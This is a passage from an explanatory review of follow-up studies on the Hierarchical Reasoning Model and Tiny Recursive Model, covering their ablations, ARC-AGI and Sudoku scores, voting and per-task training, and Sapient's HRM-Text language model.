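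These results are reasonable evidence that the two-speed design can help a language model. They provide little evidence about the 2025 puzzle scores, because the new version takes three L steps per cycle, normalises its states differently and sends corrections back through up to five steps instead of two. The benchmarks also differ. ARC-C is a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI.

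## Later studies by other researchers

### One module or two

Researchers at MIT soon ran a variant of the foundation's transformer experiment. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the H-module, enlarged the L-module from four layers to eight and ran it once per pass. The single module did about as well as the full HRM, or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Much of the time difference comes from computing only eight layers per pass instead of HRM's 24. Ge and colleagues don't name the puzzle used in this comparison, but the experiments they do label use Sudoku, so the comparison probably wasn't run on ARC-AGI.

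The MIT experiment changed the number of modules, the number of hidden states and the amount of computation all at once. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of separate modules on their own. They compared two separate modules with one shared module, keeping the fast and slow states and the total number of parameters the same. The shared module did better on ARC-AGI-1 and on mazes. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, and the two versions were nearly equal on arithmetic puzzles. This supports the foundation's view that HRM didn't need one network for planning and another for details. The comparison doesn't test whether the two speeds help, because both versions had them.

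Another result in the same paper fits the foundation's account less well. A network with no recurrence scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1, whereas single-pass models in ARC Prize's experiments scored about 19%. If 33.5% is the right baseline, HRM's repeated computation adds about seven points rather than 20. But the comparison is unreliable because the table may compare a new control with older runs. Shakhvalieva and colleagues describe their HRM and TRM baselines as retrained, yet both have exactly their published ARC-AGI-1 scores. On Sudoku, the same non-recurrent network scored 18.3%, compared with 50.0% for HRM.

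### TRM and the value of inner recursion

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplified HRM much further and scored higher. It has a single two-layer network, though it still updates two states. Jolicoeur-Martineau noticed that HRM's slow state is simply the current answer in encoded form, while the fast state holds intermediate work that doesn't decode to a solution. TRM's states are therefore called $y$, the answer, and $z$, the working notes. With $x$ as the encoded puzzle, one round is

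$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \quad \text{six times, then} \quad y \leftarrow f(y + z) \quad \text{once.}$$

The same network $f$ can do both jobs because the input includes the puzzle for one job but not the other. Each pass has three rounds of seven calls to this two-layer network, for a total of 21 calls, or 42 layers of computation. Training backpropagates through all seven calls of the last round, whereas HRM's one-step gradient covers only the last two calls. TRM keeps HRM's outer loop, augmented data, vote and puzzle labels. It therefore also has a label table as large as HRM's, which its advertised 7 million parameters don't include.

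On the public evaluation sets, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. HRM scored 40.3% and 5.0% on the same sets; its lower scores on hidden tasks are not comparable. TRM led by about 17 tasks out of 400 on the first benchmark and three out of 120 on the second, so chance could account for much of the difference. Even a tie would count against the original explanation of HRM's performance, since TRM has about a quarter of the network parameters and no separate planning module.

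Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested TRM's parts one at a time, on the hard Sudoku set:

| Version | Sudoku score |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% |
| HRM, for comparison | 55.0% |

The change to the gradient made the largest difference. TRM scored almost as low as HRM when it used HRM's one-step gradient, even with all its other changes. Inner recursion can therefore be very useful if training backpropagates through the whole recursion. Schürholt's experiments for ARC Prize could not have shown this, because they varied the inner steps but kept HRM's training method. His result is a fair assessment of HRM as published, but not of inner recursion in general.

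The advantage of two states over one seems to contradict Ge and colleagues' finding that removing one did not reduce performance. However, they used HRM's training method, which may have limited the second state's benefit. The result for separate networks is also less clear than it looks, because that version had twice as many parameters, and larger networks overfitted the 1,000 training puzzles.

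None of these tests used ARC-AGI, and they used a version of TRM without attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate distant cells. That version was the best on Sudoku but scored only 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 44.6% for the version with attention. The Sudoku results therefore don't reliably show which parts of TRM produced the higher ARC-AGI-1 score.

Sending corrections through more steps does not always help, either. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a recursive model to recover the missing operators in arithmetic expressions, and varied only which steps the corrections passed through. The best setting scored 71.2% on expressions whose values lay outside the training range. Another setting sent corrections through the same number of steps but spread them differently. It was nearly perfect within the training range but scored only 17.9% outside it. Each setting had one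 run, but a gap of 53 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

A later model suggests that the two speeds may matter even if the two modules don't. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced TRM's two states with one state $s$, whose 512 channels change at different rates:

$$s \leftarrow (1-a) \odot s + a \odot f(s + x)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel, and the formula omits a step that rescales $s$ before it enters the network. A channel with rate $a = 1$ copies the network's latest output, while one with a rate of 1/49 averages over many outputs. The model's answer comes only from the slower half of the channels. The model scored 91.2% on Sudoku, 81.9% when all channels shared a single rate, and 55.0% with no averaging, although the version without averaging solved 99.3% of its training puzzles.

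Glass and colleagues argue that a slow path to the answer prevents overfitting. HRM's H-module may have had a similar effect, which would be a more modest role than planning. Glass and colleagues' model scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, but they tested the different rates only on Sudoku. The Universal Reasoning Model (URM), a looped transformer with one state and without different speeds, scored higher on ARC-AGI-1, with 53.8% from a single answer. URM had twice as many layers as TRM and trained for twice as many epochs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its design. Its result still shows that a model can greatly exceed HRM's score without a hierarchy.

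### Refining or guessing

The HRM paper justified its one-step gradient by assuming that the model settles at a fixed point, a state that further steps don't change. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that the paper's own plot doesn't support this, because the states were still changing at the end of the plotted run. That run used seven steps in each of seven cycles, far more than the actual experiments. Forcing TRM to iterate towards a true fixed point made it slower and less accurate, so settling isn't essential to this kind of model.

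Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the assumption that HRM settles on solutions, which implies that it should not change a correct answer. They gave almost finished Sudokus, with a single row or even a single cell blank, to an HRM trained on very hard ones. It kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it found the solution in the first passes and then changed it to a wrong one, and occasionally it never solved a puzzle with one empty cell. HRM can make these errors because nothing forces it to preserve the cells already filled in.

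Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to HRM's training. The model is trained to go straight from its current state to the finished grid on every pass, and the training puzzles are all extremely hard, so it gets little training on nearly solved ones. Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised the score on hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%. Ge and colleagues had already compared HRM's training to that of diffusion models, which generate images by learning to recover a clean picture from a noisy one. On that view, HRM's training included many very noisy examples and hardly any slightly noisy ones.

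Ren and Liu also followed individual puzzles through the outer loop. The average error over many puzzles falls smoothly with each pass, as one would expect from gradual refinement. On a single puzzle, the error usually stays flat for many passes, then either drops to zero almost at once or never reaches it. The model can also get stuck at a false fixed point, a stable state that decodes to a wrong grid. In one example, the model reached the true solution in one or two passes when it started nearer to that solution, but stayed trapped for many passes or permanently when it started nearer to the false fixed point. They conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning.

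"Guessing" is a loose word for what a deterministic network does, but it led to the useful prediction that more attempts from different starting points should help. Voting over nine relabelled copies of each puzzle raised the original model's score to 73.2%. Adding ten saved versions of the network and the easier training puzzles raised it to 96.9%, with no change to the architecture.

These results complicate the foundation's account of the outer loop without contradicting its measurements. ARC Prize reported average scores, which can rise steadily even if each puzzle is solved in one jump. But Ren and Liu studied Sudoku and, more briefly, mazes. Their account may not apply to ARC-AGI, because the grids in the HRM paper's ARC-AGI examples improved by small corrections. Ge and colleagues also tried letting the halting signal stop HRM early during testing, which the foundation had left as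 an open question for ARC-AGI, but got the best results by running every pass.

### Changing the label and removing the vote

The foundation had concluded that HRM finds each task's rule through its puzzle label. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on TRM, using a trained copy that ARC Prize had released from its verification work. With the correct labels, the model solved 40.0% of the 400 public evaluation tasks on its first answer. It solved none when the labels were random or when every task had the same blank label.

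A wrong label directs the network to apply a different task's rule, so the design should make it fail. The result with a blank label is more informative because it shows that the model can't use clues in the test grid instead. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label works like a key that retrieves a stored program, which the shared network then runs. They present this as a hypothesis because they examined only the model's answers, not the network's internal states.

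In their recursion test, the model reached 38.25% after the first recursion step and levelled off at 40.5%. This is also consistent with ARC Prize's finding that training HRM with many passes mattered far more than using them at test time.

Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM's score fell from 40.0% to 29.25%, a loss of 43 tasks, without the vote over 1,000 augmented versions. Schürholt had found that HRM lost relatively little when he used fewer versions in the vote. These results can both be right, because Schürholt only reduced the number of votes, and the first few dozen may provide most of the benefit, as the nine relabelled Sudokus did for HRM. The scoring also differs, since Roye-Azar and colleagues counted only the first answer and the foundation allowed two. Voting matters a good deal, but 1,000 votes are probably far more than the model needs.

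### Training on one task at a time

ARC Prize had guessed that an HRM trained separately on each evaluation task would roughly match CompressARC's 21%. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, later ran essentially this experiment with TRM. For each task, they started from random weights and trained only on that task's demonstration pairs and their augmented versions. Their best score was 19.6%.

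The guess was therefore good, at least for TRM, HRM's closest relative. But Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's results also weaken the foundation's conclusion that learning across tasks has limited benefits. When they first trained TRM on the 400 public training tasks and then adapted it to each evaluation task separately, its best score rose to 37.5%. Nearly half of that score depended on what TRM had learned from other tasks.

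This second experiment is also close to the one that N8 Programs had proposed for HRM, expecting similar scores. TRM scored 37.5%, seven points below its published 44.6%, so it kept most of its performance. Unlike HRM's original score, this result is evidence that a model of this type can learn from the easier tasks and apply what it learned to harder ones it has never seen.

The amount of training matters as much as the method. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck fixed the number of augmented versions of a task and the total number of examples shown to the model at each stage. Without earlier training, TRM scored 1.9% with about 15,000 examples per task from 1,001 versions, and 19.6% with about 300,000. More examples helped in every comparison, so TRM might score above 19.6% with even more. At about 300,000 examples per task, a full run of 400 tasks took about 150 hours on one high-end graphics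 card.

The authors gave the same budgets to VARC, an 18-million-parameter model that treats the grids as images. Its best scores were 35.5% without earlier training and 40.0% with it. How much a model gains from other tasks therefore depends heavily on its design, so CompressARC's score alone could not have shown how much HRM gains from them. The authors decline to rank VARC against TRM because VARC is more than twice TRM's size and they ran each setting only once.

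*How to Train Your HRM* reaches a compatible conclusion by comparing ways of dividing limited computing time between training on many tasks together and specialising a copy of the model for each one. Training jointly on all the training and evaluation tasks worked best and warranted at least two-thirds of the computing time available at test time. Early training on the public tasks alone gave a head start that did not always last.

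Neri and colleagues gave HRM, TRM and URM one extra state each, without adding network parameters, to test whether a deeper hierarchy would help. Their training budget was too small to settle the question, and they left it open. They used part of one graphics card and trained on 32 or 48 examples at a time, compared with 768 in TRM's published training. With two answers allowed per test input, the original HRM and the extended HRM they scored solved no tasks, even though both got about 60% of the individual symbols right. Both versions of TRM also solved none. With a different random seed, the original HRM still scored 58% on symbols, but the extended one fell to 42%. Fully trained models may vary less between seeds, but few of the ARC-AGI comparisons in these later studies report repeated runs.

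### Refinement loops in the 2025 prize results

The foundation subtitled its 2025 competition review "Year of the Refinement Loop". TRM won the $50,000 first prize for papers, and the team that won the competition, NVARC, combined TRM-based components with a larger model that trained at test time. NVARC scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with TRM's 7.8% on the public ones, but ARC Prize did not report how much the TRM components added.

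The review defines a refinement loop as a process that repeatedly changes a program, using a feedback signal to bring it closer to a goal. This definition covers quite different systems. In one type, a language model writes candidate programs, checks them against the demonstration pairs and revises those that fail. The company Poetiq built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to about $30. TRM and HRM have no such check at test time. Their feedback comes during training, when the procedure compares each pass's answer with the correct grid and adjusts the weights. The foundation recognised this difference in its review. The evidence from HRM's outer loop therefore supports practising refinement during training, but it has little bearing on the loops that raised the commercial models' scores.

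### Sapient's language model

Sapient Intelligence kept the two modules in its language model, HRM-Text, which cost about $1,500 to train. The HRM-Text paper tests the architecture separately from the training method, which the 2025 paper did not do. Wang and colleagues changed the training so that the model learned to predict only responses, not the instructions before them, and could read each instruction as a whole instead of strictly from left to right. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, these changes raised an ordinary transformer's score from 40.6% to 53.2%. Replacing the transformer with HRM then raised the score to 60.7%. The training method again accounted for more of the gain than the architecture, but the architecture contributed much more than in the foundation's ARC-AGI experiments.

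The same paper gives a practical reason for keeping the modules separate. Each step of HRM runs only half the network, while each step of a shared-module design like TRM's runs all of it. At 0.6 billion parameters, HRM scored 78.4% on a test of school mathematics and the TRM version scored 78.5%, but HRM needed half the computation. At one billion parameters, the researchers cut the TRM version's steps to keep the computation equal, and its training became unstable.

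*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) reports less encouraging results for the two speeds. It describes adding a second state and HRM's fast and slow schedule to a looped language model, with one module serving both states. The change raised scores on three benchmarks by more than a point, lowered them on three others by more than a point, and substantially lowered the score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. A version with separate modules, the design HRM-Text uses, was still being evaluated.
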